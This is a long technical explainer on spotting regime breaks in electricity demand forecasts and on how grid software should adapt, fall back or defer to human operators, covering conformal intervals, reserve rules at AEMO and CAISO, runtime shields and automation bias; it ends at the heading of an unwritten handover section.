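Hourly intervals can understate the error over a whole day even when each one is correct, because errors often keep the same sign all day. The day's total error matters for reserve in pumped-storage plants, which can run out of water. When Nikseresht treated the hourly errors as independent, the day's total error fell outside its 95% range on 48% of days in New England and 56% in PJM. Accounting for the correlations between hours reduced these figures to 6% and 5%.

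### Conformal intervals

The regression models' intervals came from split conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The method takes a model's errors on past days left out of training and ranks them by size. With 99 such errors and a target of 90%, the interval extends as far as the tenth-largest error. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) explains that the interval then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A break violates that condition because the days after it differ from the days before.

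Persistent errors violate it too. In the New York data, yearly coverage of one kind of conformal interval ranged from 83.3% to 93.4% against a target of 90%. Coverage was lowest in 2016, not 2020, so it can fall below target for a year without a disruption as obvious as a lockdown.

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the assumption with feedback. If q is the half-width of the interval and α is the target share of misses, then

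next q = q + η × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and the step size η sets how fast the interval changes. Let α be 0.1, η be 0.5 and q be 1.6 standard deviations. Each miss then widens the interval by 0.45, and each success narrows it by 0.05. If a break causes a constant error of 3, the interval is too narrow on the first four days and first covers demand on day 5. After that it misses one day in ten. Coverage over the first 100 days is 87%, and over 1,000 days it is 89.7%.

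The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of errors no larger than some maximum B. The number of misses beyond the expected 10% can never exceed (B + η) ÷ η. With B = 10, that limit is 21 extra misses, and they can all come in a row. Over several years they would hardly change the average miss rate, but three straight weeks of misses would matter a great deal to a control room. The interval also widens only after a miss, so it gives no warning of the first bad day.

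A larger step would shorten the run of misses. With η = 2, the interval in the example covers demand on day 2. But in normal times it would narrow by 0.2 after every success and widen by 1.8 after every miss, so operators would see it swing when nothing had changed.

Gui and colleagues worked out when this instability is unavoidable. Over 1,000 days, a perfect 90% interval misses 100 on average, but chance typically moves the count by about nine or ten. A method that must keep the count much closer to 100 sometimes has to widen or narrow a correct interval just to balance the total. A looser limit avoids nearly all of this instability. Their method uses the ordinary split conformal interval and overrides it only when the count is about to leave the permitted range. After a break, that override would probably come later than the usual adaptive response, so the added stability wouldn't help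 on the first bad days.

Feedback does restore average coverage in practice. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study of European electricity prices in which feedback raised coverage from about 74% to the 80% target. Demand may be harder to handle. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out that seasonal shifts, sudden weather changes and changes in volatility can all affect demand at the same time.

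### A conformal test for a break

The same ranking can serve as an alarm. Each day, the software calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors so far that are at least as large as today's. If the days are exchangeable, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale is a running bet against this. An imaginary stake starts at 1 and is multiplied each day by a factor such as 0.5 ÷ √p, which is large when p is small. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

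Suppose the software has recorded 99 ordinary errors when a break begins. The first new error is larger than all of them, and each of the next three is slightly smaller than the one before but still larger than the original 99. The p-values are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the stake grows to 5, 18, 52 and 131. With a threshold of 100, the alarm comes on day 4.

A 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm is a stronger guarantee than the cumulative-sum test gives. But it depends on exchangeability, the assumption that errors are equally likely to occur in any order, so persistent errors in the demand forecast can set off the alarm even when the regime hasn't broken. The stake also shrinks by almost a fifth on a typical day in normal conditions. After a calm year it would be so small that it would take weeks to recover, even after a large break. Engineers can restart the bet at intervals,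 but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Unusual inputs

A review of AI in small local grids, *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how demand depends on them. Monitoring software can measure data drift as a distance between two sets of inputs, but it has to look for concept drift in the forecast errors.

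Software can check a model's inputs before the outcome is known. If tomorrow's forecast temperature is below anything in the training data, the software can flag it today, or several days ahead if the weather forecast reaches that far. One system operator entered Winter Storm Elliott with no demand data for such cold, and this simple check would have caught the problem.

Counting how many past days resemble tomorrow in temperature, wind and type of day is better than checking each input separately, which can miss an unusual combination. The record may contain plenty of very cold days and Christmas weekends but no very cold Christmas weekend. PJM's software already searches for similar days to help with the forecast, so the lack of a close match could also serve as a warning. To catch broken meters, the system can look for a demand reading that stays exactly the same for several hours, which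 almost certainly comes from a frozen meter.

How far the weather passes a threshold for extreme conditions is more informative than whether it passes. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a heat wave as three or more consecutive days with highs above the 95th percentile for that calendar month. Under its rules, 6.2% to 9.8% of the test hours were extreme, equivalent to 23 to 36 days a year, which is too often for a break alarm. A warm spell in March can also count as a heat wave even though the model has seen much hotter days in July. During Winter Storm Uri, temperatures in Texas were about 8°C below the threshold for extreme cold.

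A large change in the inputs does not always cause a large forecast error. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this on road traffic with two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which forecast a new series without training on it. They measured how much the traffic readings changed across each of nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the models forecast as well as before or better. In one dataset, the weekend shift changed the readings the least of the three shifts but raised the error by up to 29%.

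The reason is that these models rescale recent data before forecasting. If traffic halves at every hour, the rescaled data keeps the same shape and the forecast halves too. The models are less accurate when the shape of the day changes, even if the average stays the same. Demand forecasts from such models should behave similarly, so a uniform 10% drop might barely affect their accuracy, but a later morning peak could reduce it. EDF's model instead responds to the actual temperature, so record cold takes it outside the curves it has learned.

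### Disagreement among models

Models that fit the past equally well can give different forecasts for conditions missing from the historical data. In the earlier heat-pump example, a straight line and a model that includes the backup heater agree at 30°F but differ by 2,000 MW at 10°F. An operator who sees that gap has reason not to put much trust in either forecast, even without knowing which model is right. Operators can make this comparison, like an input check, before the cold arrives.

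Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the regime still holds than disagreement is that it has broken. Models trained on the same working days will all forecast normal demand for the first Tuesday of a lockdown, and all of the forecasts will be too high. An input check won't flag the day either, because the weather is ordinary and the calendar shows a weekday.

Adding a model with a different assumption helps detect a break, but only once some forecast errors are known. EDF's "every day is Saturday" forecast disagrees with the others on every normal weekday, so disagreement alone is not a warning. But if the Saturday forecast is more accurate than the others on a Monday, the operator learns that something has changed and roughly what.

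Combining several detectors can reduce false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, has four, including a cumulative-sum test and a check on the inputs, and raises an alarm when three detect a break. It detected 98% of breaks, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. If the 3% rate applied to every daily check, the system would raise about 11 false alarms a year. A majority vote could also work badly during a lockdown, when tests based on forecast errors raise alarms but those based on inputs do not. For electricity demand, it seems safer to show the operator which detector raised the alarm, since changes in the inputs and changes in the forecast errors suggest different kinds of break.

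### Can pretrained models give a second opinion?

Pretrained time-series models, which learn from large collections of data from many fields, seem well suited to checking a local model's forecasts because they don't share its training history and they base their own forecasts on the most recent data. But this check is useful for detecting breaks only if the pretrained model is accurate on ordinary days.

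Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested five such models on Texas demand from 2018, but not on a break from past conditions. Without local training, the models' average day-ahead errors ranged from 7.77% to 12.25% of peak demand. Training on 2017 Texas data reduced the errors to between 2.82% and 3.10%. If a model without local training is off by 8% on a normal day, its disagreement with the main forecast can't reliably reveal a 5% drop in demand. Local training improves accuracy, but the model then learns the same past relationships as the main model.

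The newer Chronos-2 does better. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* found that it forecast many kinds of series accurately without local training. But it was weak on rare events and long horizons, which led to larger errors on data from system operators. The weakness on rare events is a serious drawback if the model is used to detect breaks.

System operators' own forecasts are also hard to beat. *EnergyBench* (2026) is running a live comparison in several European countries. From 16 October to 2 November 2026, a conventional machine-learning model with two years of local training matched the operators overall but had 22% more error when forecasting demand. Eighteen autumn days is a short test, but because it was live, no model could have seen the answers beforehand.

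Tests on old data don't have this advantage. *t₀* (2026) reports that a data collection used to train many public models contains the electricity demand of Victoria, Australia, twice. A popular software guide uses the same demand series to compare such models. The real series in the collection all end before 2022, so some may include the 2020 lockdowns. If a pretrained model handles spring 2020 well, it may have learned from lockdown data that no forecaster had at the time.

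### News from outside the data

People often learn of a coming break from a government order or a storm warning, like the one before Winter Storm Elliott, before any measurement shows it. Control-room staff may also hear from a steel mill that it plans to shut down. A model that takes in only temperature, the calendar and past demand has none of this information.

Zimmermann and Ziel's European model performed worse without information about the lockdowns than with it. One of its components tracks how demand slowly rises and falls with the economy, and assumes that the current trend will continue. This component helped less in many countries during the first lockdowns.

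A forecaster can enter news as a break date, as EDF's researchers did for France, or as a probability. In the Bayesian example, the software assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break each day, so a first error of 3 raised the probability to only 2%. If an operator reads of a lockdown order and sets the chance for that morning at 50%, the same error raises it to 95%. The software can work out from the first day's data how many megawatts demand has fallen, so the operator doesn't have to estimate this in advance, which people find hard, as India's lights-off event showed.

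The date entered for a break can be wrong. In France, for example, behaviour changed a day before the official lockdown. Spreading the probability over several days would allow for such errors. The end of a break is harder to date, because offices and schools reopen gradually and no single order restores the old pattern. PJM's recovery alarm in June 2020 may therefore have been more useful than its April alarm.

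News can also be a false alarm. If the operator enters a 50% probability of a break and the first day's error is zero, the probability falls to 24%, and after five such days it is about 13%. It falls slowly because a few days of data can't rule out a small break.

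## Should the system adapt, fall back or ask the operator?

After an alarm, a forecasting or control system can respond in four ways, and the best choice depends on what has changed. It can relearn from recent data, as EDF's Kalman filters did during the French lockdown. It can keep its forecast and recommend more reserve. It can switch to a fallback, such as a forecast that treats every day as a Saturday. Or it can defer by asking the operator or handing over the decision.

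| What has changed | What usually helps | What can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| How people use electricity | Relearning, with a break date from the operator | Waiting for the old pattern to return |
| The weather, which is outside the range of past data | More reserve, and a question to the operator | Relearning, which may finish after the storm does |
| A meter or tool, which has failed | A fallback that doesn't use it, and a warning | Relearning from the false readings |
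| How the grid responds to a disturbance | Cautious settings that engineers chose in advance | A question to the operator when only seconds remain |

An alarm often doesn't show what kind of break has occurred. A frozen meter and a lockdown can both produce a week of negative residuals, and if the software retrains when the meter is at fault, it builds the false readings into the model. Scheduling extra reserve is a sensible first step while someone looks for the cause, as long as there is time to start the plants. The reserve costs money, but operators can drop it the next day.

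### When is it worth asking?

Asking the operator takes up their attention and delays the decision. The software should therefore ask only if

machine's expected loss > operator's expected loss + cost of attention + cost of delay

An expected loss is the average cost of a decision's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected loss is $400,000 if the machine decides and $250,000 if the operator does, and that the operator's attention costs $50,000. Asking the operator would then cost $300,000 in total, which is $100,000 less than letting the machine decide. But if waiting for an answer costs another $150,000, the total rises to $450,000 and the machine should go ahead, even though the operator would make the better decision.

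Other responses can be compared the same way. If extra reserve costs 80 and lowers the machine's expected loss from 400 to 200, the total is 280, which is slightly cheaper than asking the operator even when there is no delay.

The machine's expected loss depends on the probability of a break. Suppose its loss is 100 on a normal day and 700 after a break, so a 50% chance of a break gives the 400 in the example. If asking the operator leads to a loss of 300 in both cases and delay adds nothing, asking is worthwhile once the probability of a break exceeds one third. If delay adds 150, the threshold rises to 58%. In the earlier Bayesian example, three large errors in a row raised the probability to 2%, 54% and then 99%. The software would ask on the second day if delay added nothing, and on the third if it added 150.

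Operators can easily handle a question on a quiet afternoon, but during a storm, answering one takes them away from other problems. Breaks from past conditions also tend to affect many places at once, so a system that monitors 20 zones separately could ask 20 questions in the same hour. It would be better to ask one question about the whole region.

Engineers can reduce the harm from delay by letting the software take a cautious step while it waits for the operator. For example, it could order a slow-starting plant to prepare to run, and the operator could cancel that order later.

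### Learning when to defer

Nobody knows these losses exactly, so researchers have developed methods called learning to defer, which estimate the rule from past cases. For each case, the method needs a description of the situation, the machine's decision, the human's decision and the outcome. It then looks for a rule r, equal to 1 when the system should ask and 0 when it shouldn't, that minimises the sum over all cases of

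(1 − r) × machine's loss + r × (human's loss + cost of asking)

One way to decide when to ask the operator is to train one model to predict the machine's loss and another to predict the operator's. The system then asks whenever the operator's predicted loss plus a penalty for asking is lower than the machine's predicted loss.

A simpler rule is to ask the operator whenever the model's confidence is low. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites an analysis showing that such thresholds are enough only under restrictive conditions. In grid operation, the rule can fail in two ways. During record cold, the model's confidence may be low, but the operator may have no better information. On the first morning of a lockdown, confidence is high because the weather is ordinary, so the system doesn't ask the operator, who knows about the lockdown from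 the news.

The review also describes robots that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. A similar method could work for unit commitment. The system would have little reason to ask the operator if it would commit the same plants at both ends of the demand interval, but the operator's opinion could change the decision if the top end required two more plants than the bottom. The interval has to be reliable, though, and a break from past conditions can make it far too narrow.

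Learning to defer requires examples of human decisions during breaks, which are scarce. Nikseresht's detector raised only 11 alarms in New England in nine years. Suppose asking the operator saves 100 on average, as in the example, but the saving varies between breaks with a standard deviation of 300. With 11 breaks, the standard error of the average is about 90, so they would hardly be enough to tell whether asking helps. Reducing the standard error to 25 would take 144 breaks, or more than a century at New England's rate.

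Ordinary days can't supply the missing data, because the model is usually accurate on them and a method trained on them would learn that asking the operator is rarely worthwhile. System operators could pool their records, much as Chen and colleagues trained one network on several regions, although operators in different control rooms may differ in skill and knowledge.

System operators could easily collect better records by saving every forecast before and after a control-room operator changes it. A correction has almost no effect on how much electricity people use, so analysts can score both versions against actual demand. Decisions such as switching a line are harder to score, because operators see the result of only the action they took. Analysts would need a simulator to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

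### Do operators do better than the software?

Under the deferral rule, asking is preferable only if the operator is likely to decide better, and research on people working with AI gives some reason for doubt. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, human-AI teams almost never combined the full strengths of both partners, and the results depended strongly on the users' expertise and how the team worked together.

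The review also reports that people systematically misjudge when to delegate, which is a reason for the software to prompt the operator instead of waiting for the operator to notice a problem. Adding an explanation may not help much. In the reviewed studies, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's output, but reduced overreliance only when they made the output easy to check.

Operators may still have an advantage over the people in many experiments, because they can know things that aren't in the software's data. The record on power grids is mixed. Manual corrections helped at PJM during the lockdowns and probably at two utilities during Winter Storm Elliott. But India's operator badly underestimated the effect of the lights-off event, and EDF's researchers made their competition forecasts about 3% worse by changing their method.

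The most detailed record of routine corrections comes from CAISO, the system operator for most of California. Its real-time market uses load forecasts about an hour, 15 minutes and 5 minutes ahead, and operators can add megawatts to these forecasts or subtract them before each run. CAISO calls this load conformance or imbalance conformance. FERC (2020) lists CAISO's reasons, including errors in the load forecast, wind and solar output that differs from its forecast, plant outages and sudden changes in the weather.

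These adjustments are large and mostly upward. According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), operators added an average of about 1,400 MW, or about 6% of CAISO's average demand, to the 15-minute market's forecast between 6 and 7 p.m. They added only about 430 MW to the 5-minute market's forecast for the same hour.

Much of the adjustment is probably reserve, not a correction to a demand forecast that was too low. The market monitor notes that operators also use it to create spare capacity that can raise output quickly, which they need in the evening because solar output falls while demand is still high. If operators were only correcting the forecast, it would be odd for the adjustment to be three times as large in one market as in the other. The 15-minute forecast is made earlier, so its errors should be somewhat larger,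 but software could easily remove an average error of nearly 1,000 MW at the same hour every day.

The monitor calls CAISO an outlier among the western areas that share its real-time market, most of which make larger adjustments in the 5-minute market than in the 15-minute one. CAISO's adjustments grew sharply in 2017 and have kept changing since. The largest average evening adjustment was about 400 MW lower in 2025 than in each of the two previous years, but the largest morning one rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to about 770 MW in 2025. The evening figure fell further, to just over 1,000 MW, in the last three months of 2025, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Q4 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

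Operators made their biggest forecast adjustments in unusual conditions. They added 2,500 MW or more in the middle of the day on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low, and made most of the extreme evening adjustments during a record heat wave in late May. Human judgement should be most valuable on such days. The monitor analysed the size of the adjustments and their effect on prices, which doesn't show whether they brought the forecast closer to actual demand.

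The adjustments contribute to higher evening prices in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market. CAISO (2026) reported that better market processes had reduced its use of load conformance and lowered costs. Powerex (2020), a Canadian electricity trader with a financial interest in those prices, supported manual changes because the market would otherwise run on outdated information, but it wanted CAISO to move towards objective methods based on data.

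Raising the demand forecast to hold extra reserve also makes it harder for a system to learn when to ask the operator. Suppose an operator expects demand of 25,000 MW, enters 26,400 MW to be safe, and demand turns out to be 25,000 MW. The record shows an error of 5.6%, although the operator's expectation was correct. A deferral method trained on such records would rate operators as poor forecasters and stop asking them. Control-room software should therefore have separate fields for the demand the operator expects and the extra capacity they want.

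### Reserve that grows with uncertainty

Australia's system operator, AEMO, calculates how much extra capacity uncertainty calls for. Its method starts from a region's excess supply:

excess supply = available controllable capacity + support from neighbouring regions + forecast wind and solar output − forecast demand

The forecast uncertainty measure (FUM) is the number of megawatts by which actual excess supply could fall short of the forecast, at a chosen confidence level. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) puts that level at 95%, so if the method is accurate, the shortfall should exceed the FUM about one time in twenty.

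Because the FUM covers supply as well as demand, it can reflect power plants that turn out to be unavailable. This is an advantage over an interval that covers only demand, since plant failures were a bigger problem than forecast errors during both Uri and Elliott.

AEMO uses the FUM to decide when to warn the market that reserves are low. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) sets the thresholds as

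LOR1 = the larger of LCR2 and FUM

LOR2 = the larger of LCR and FUM

LOR stands for lack of reserve, and LOR2 is the more serious warning. LCR is the capacity the region would lose in the largest single failure AEMO considers credible, and LCR2 is the capacity it would lose if the two largest such failures happened in succession. The next table uses invented figures, with forecast reserves of 800 MW on both days.

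| | Ordinary day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| LCR (MW) | 600 | 600 |
| LCR2 (MW) | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| FUM (MW) | 450 | 900 |
| LOR1 threshold (MW) | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| LOR2 threshold (MW) | 600 | 900 |
| Most serious warning at 800 MW | LOR1 | LOR2 |

With a fixed threshold based only on plant failures, AEMO would issue the same warning on both days.

Since June 2024, AEMO has calculated the FUM with quantile regression, which fits a curve to past errors using an uneven penalty. For the level that 95% of errors stay below, the penalty is 0.95 for each megawatt an error is above the curve and 0.05 for each megawatt it is below. The inputs include temperature, sunshine, expected wind and solar output, the fuel mix, the time and how far ahead the forecast is. For forecasts less than 24 hours ahead, they also include the current demand forecast error.

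That last input can increase the FUM after a break, but only once the demand forecast has started to miss. The size of the increase still depends on past errors, in data going back to 2012. An earlier version, which used a different statistical model, drew on more than a billion past forecasts, and AEMO retrained it every quarter, according to Akman. Even a record that large may contain few cases like the next break.

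AEMO also limits the FUM's size and how much it can change from one calculation to the next, to protect the market from an absurd figure if the software malfunctions. But on the first day of a real break, these limits could also hold the FUM down when it should jump. An operator who knows the cause could decide whether the jump is believable, so this would be a good time for the software to prompt the operator. Beyond 72 hours, AEMO sets the FUM to zero, and the thresholds depend only on possible equipment failures.

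The 95% level is in dispute. Shell Energy and two industry groups asked AEMO to lower it to 50%, arguing that the 95% level caused unnecessary warnings, which can lead AEMO to prepare expensive emergency reserves. AEMO kept 95% and postponed the question to a wider review. In that review, the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AEMO’s ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) again raised the concern that unnecessary warnings cost consumers money. The review also covers AEMO's proposal to apply uncertainty measures to load forecasts.

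A 50% level would treat forecasts that are too high and too low as equally costly. That makes sense for estimating expected demand, but a shortage usually costs far more than spare capacity. If being one megawatt short costs 19 times as much as holding one megawatt too many, the level that minimises expected cost is 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%.

In 2025, California's day-ahead process divided this task between operators and software. Operators commit capacity above the load forecast in case demand is higher or renewable output lower than expected, as Hildebrandt (2024), of the market monitor, explained. They chose a percentile to suit the day, and a regression model calculated the adjustment in megawatts. The monitor estimated the chosen percentiles from the size of the adjustments.

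| Percentile chosen | Share of days | Average extra capacity (MW) | Share of intervals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 52% | 0 | – |
| 50th, most of the day | 19% | 1,052 | 79% |
| 50th, peak hours only | 13% | 1,538 | 81% |
| 75th | 11% | 1,558 | 89% |
| 97.5th | 4% | 2,732 | 98% |

This division of labour suits what people and software do well. An operator can judge from a weather warning that tomorrow will be unusual, but doesn't have to guess how many megawatts that means.

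The labels were misleading, though, because an operator who chose the 50th percentile got about 80% coverage. One reason is that the model predicted the worst quarter-hour of each hour, so the other three were usually covered.

The 97.5th percentile setting, meant for the most dangerous days, had a more serious weakness: it had the least data behind it. The model learned from 180 past days with one observation for each hour of the day, so only four or five observations lay above that percentile. In the monitor's simulation, only 1% of the model's coefficients at this level were statistically significant. The setting covered 98% of intervals on the 15 days when operators used it, but the largest shortfall of 2025, about 6,500 MW, was more than twice its average size.

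A new product called imbalance reserve now serves the same purpose in the wider western day-ahead market that opened in May 2026. CAISO initially set it to cover the 90th percentile and will consider the 97.5th for every hour of every day. The monitor warns that the higher level may be far too much for most hours, since operators rarely chose one that high. Their choices are evidence of what they thought was necessary, but 2025 was a calm year. A fixed level would also prevent operators from asking for more on days they know are unusual, unless CAISO keeps a way for them to do so.

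### What makes a good fallback?

Some breaks from past conditions leave no time to ask the operator or start another plant. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that calls for defining the conditions a system can handle, detecting when it has left them and triggering a safe fallback. A self-driving car can often pull over and stop, but a power grid has to keep matching supply to demand, so its fallback must keep running the grid with less information than the main system had.

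A fallback also has to be unaffected by whatever made the main system fail. FirstEnergy's backup server didn't help in 2003 because it ran the same stalled alarm program. Likewise, a backup forecast wouldn't help if it relied on the same broken temperature feed as the main forecast.

For some tasks, doing nothing for a while is a reasonable fallback. FirstEnergy twice managed without automatic generation control on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but a similar pause during a steep evening rise in demand could do much more harm.

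For load forecasts, blending in a fallback may be better than switching to it completely. The Saturday forecast helped only as part of a mixture. Switching to it would have raised EDF's error from 4.83% to 6.09% in the first month of lockdown, when the alarm would have been correct, and from 1.39% to 8.33% after a false alarm in normal times. But the neural networks that Wang and Wang trained on weekends reduced the error when used alone, so engineers need to test each fallback on past breaks as well as on ordinary days.

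*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an automated system more authority only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. The proposal is conceptual, but it describes what was missing in Ohio, where the failed servers alerted the IT staff, nobody told the control room, and the operators had no prepared response.

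### Runtime shields

A runtime shield checks each action that an automated controller proposes and blocks those it predicts would be unsafe. Engineers can use one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error in a simulator and may act dangerously in unfamiliar conditions. The shield checks every action against the same physical limits, so it doesn't need to detect whether conditions are new.

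*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested shields in Grid2Op, a grid control simulator. At each step, the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated one step ahead and calculated every line's loading, the power it carries as a share of its limit. If any line's loading would exceed the threshold, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing.

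Malik trained the controllers on a small grid and tested some of them on a much larger one without retraining. One version had a single level, while another had an upper level that chose a goal for the network's layout and a lower level that carried it out. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
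| Small grid, line outage | One level, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | One level, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two levels, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | One level, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | One level, shield | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two levels, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two levels, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

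After a forced outage on the small grid, the shield tripled how long the one-level controller survived, but lines still reached an average peak of 114% of their limits. A shield can block harmful actions, but it can't supply the corrective action needed when an outage has already overloaded a line.

The two-level controller survived every outage run and needed a veto only about once in four runs. This suggests it succeeded mostly by proposing better actions. Malik didn't report an outage test without the shield, so the results don't show how much the shield added.

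On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the simplest one without a shield. The shield lowered the two-level controller's peak loading but slightly raised the one-level controller's. These results don't support Malik's broader conclusion that safe control needs both two levels and a shield.

The study also has errors that make its figures less trustworthy. Malik gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and describes the large grid as having 118 connection points and 59 lines, too few to connect them all. The tests are best read as an illustration of how a shield works and as only weak evidence of how well it would protect a real grid.

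A more basic limitation is that the shield used the simulator's own model of the grid, which was correct. A real shield would depend on the state estimator and on meters that can fail. Suppose four identical lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, normally share 1,200 MW. One has tripped, but the shield's model still shows it in service. When the controller proposes disconnecting another line, the shield predicts that the three remaining lines will each carry 400 MW, 80% of their limit, and allows the action. Only two lines actually remain, and each has to carry 600 MW, 120% of its limit. MISO's state estimator had this kind of error in 2003.

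A shield also misses dangers that it doesn't calculate. Malik's shield checks how heavily lines are loaded. In April 2025, Spain's operators reconnected lines to stop the swings in power. This reduced the loading on each line but helped to raise the voltage, so a shield that checked only loading would have allowed the reconnection. Malik's shield would also miss effects that take several steps to appear, so Malik suggests that future versions look further ahead.

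Engineers can catch some of these errors by comparing the shield's prediction with the measured loading after each action. In the four-line example, a large difference would show that the model was wrong, but only after the first harmful action. The software could then stop making changes and alert the operator. This check wouldn't have helped with the first line that failed in Ohio, which was carrying 44% of its limit. The measured loading could have matched a shield's prediction until the line touched a tree.

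## How should authority pass to the operator and back?

Asking the operator only helps if the operator is ready to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators often aren't. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people, including abnormal conditions that nobody could specify in advance. The automation also handles ordinary days, so operators get little practice for abnormal ones. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

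NERC faced the same difficulty four decades later, in its 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time grid operations. NERC recommends that automation defer to a human when its inputs are outside the range for which it is valid, but warns that this person will face the riskiest situations with the least awareness of them. The recommendation still makes sense, but an operator who has accepted a model's forecasts all winter may do no better than the model in record cold unless the handover gives them enough time and information.

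### Out of the loop

Bainbridge argues that because skills fade without use, someone who has only supervised automation for a long time may control the process like a beginner. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. If automatic generation control (AGC) failed during the evening rise in demand, an out-of-practice operator might order too much generation, wait to see the effect, and then cut too much.

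Supervising also leaves people with a poorer picture of what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has to take over from failing automation in two minutes must decide without that knowledge. Telling operators to watch more closely won't solve this, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

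How well people recover from a failure depends partly on which tasks the computer had taken over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people ran a simulated control task in which the computer did varying amounts of the monitoring, deciding and acting. While the computer worked, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. This favours tools that propose a change in dispatch and leave the operator to make it, though nobody could make each change by hand for the hundreds of small plants and batteries that Great Britain's engineers now dispatch in one batch.

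The effect may differ in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence for such a trade-off in complex work weak, and they tested for the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Grid operators are more like those crews than like volunteers learning a new task.

Research with grid operators has mostly examined how they make decisions and whether they find new tools usable, rather than how well they take over from a tool that fails. PNNL, a US government laboratory, studied operators' decisions on a realistic grid simulator, using the theory that experts recognise a situation as similar to one they have handled before and choose a response that worked then. This approach is fast, but after a regime break a familiar-looking situation may behave differently.

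Bainbridge recommends that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift or by using a simulator. A simple simulator can teach basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. For load forecasting, hands-on practice would take very little effort. Operators could write down their own estimate of the next day's peak before looking at the software's, which would also show how accurate their estimates are.

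### Automation bias

Even well-trained people can rely too much on an automated aid. This automation bias can lead them to miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or to follow the aid's instruction when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 students, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

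| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed nearly two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, although they could have checked each one against an instrument on the same screen. They made these errors even though they believed the aid failed to announce some events. On average they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

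The aid still improved the overall result because it was usually right. Compared with having no aid, it increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each ordinary event and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event where it was wrong or silent. The aid failed on 12% of events in the experiment, and at those rates it would start to do more harm than good at about 20%. After a regime break, a forecast could easily be badly wrong more than 20% of the time. People might become more careful as the failures mounted, but only if they noticed them.

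Operators might check automation more carefully if they felt responsible for the result, but that feeling may be hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there, so a control room should not rely on an operator's memory to reconstruct a handover.

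### A handover, step by step

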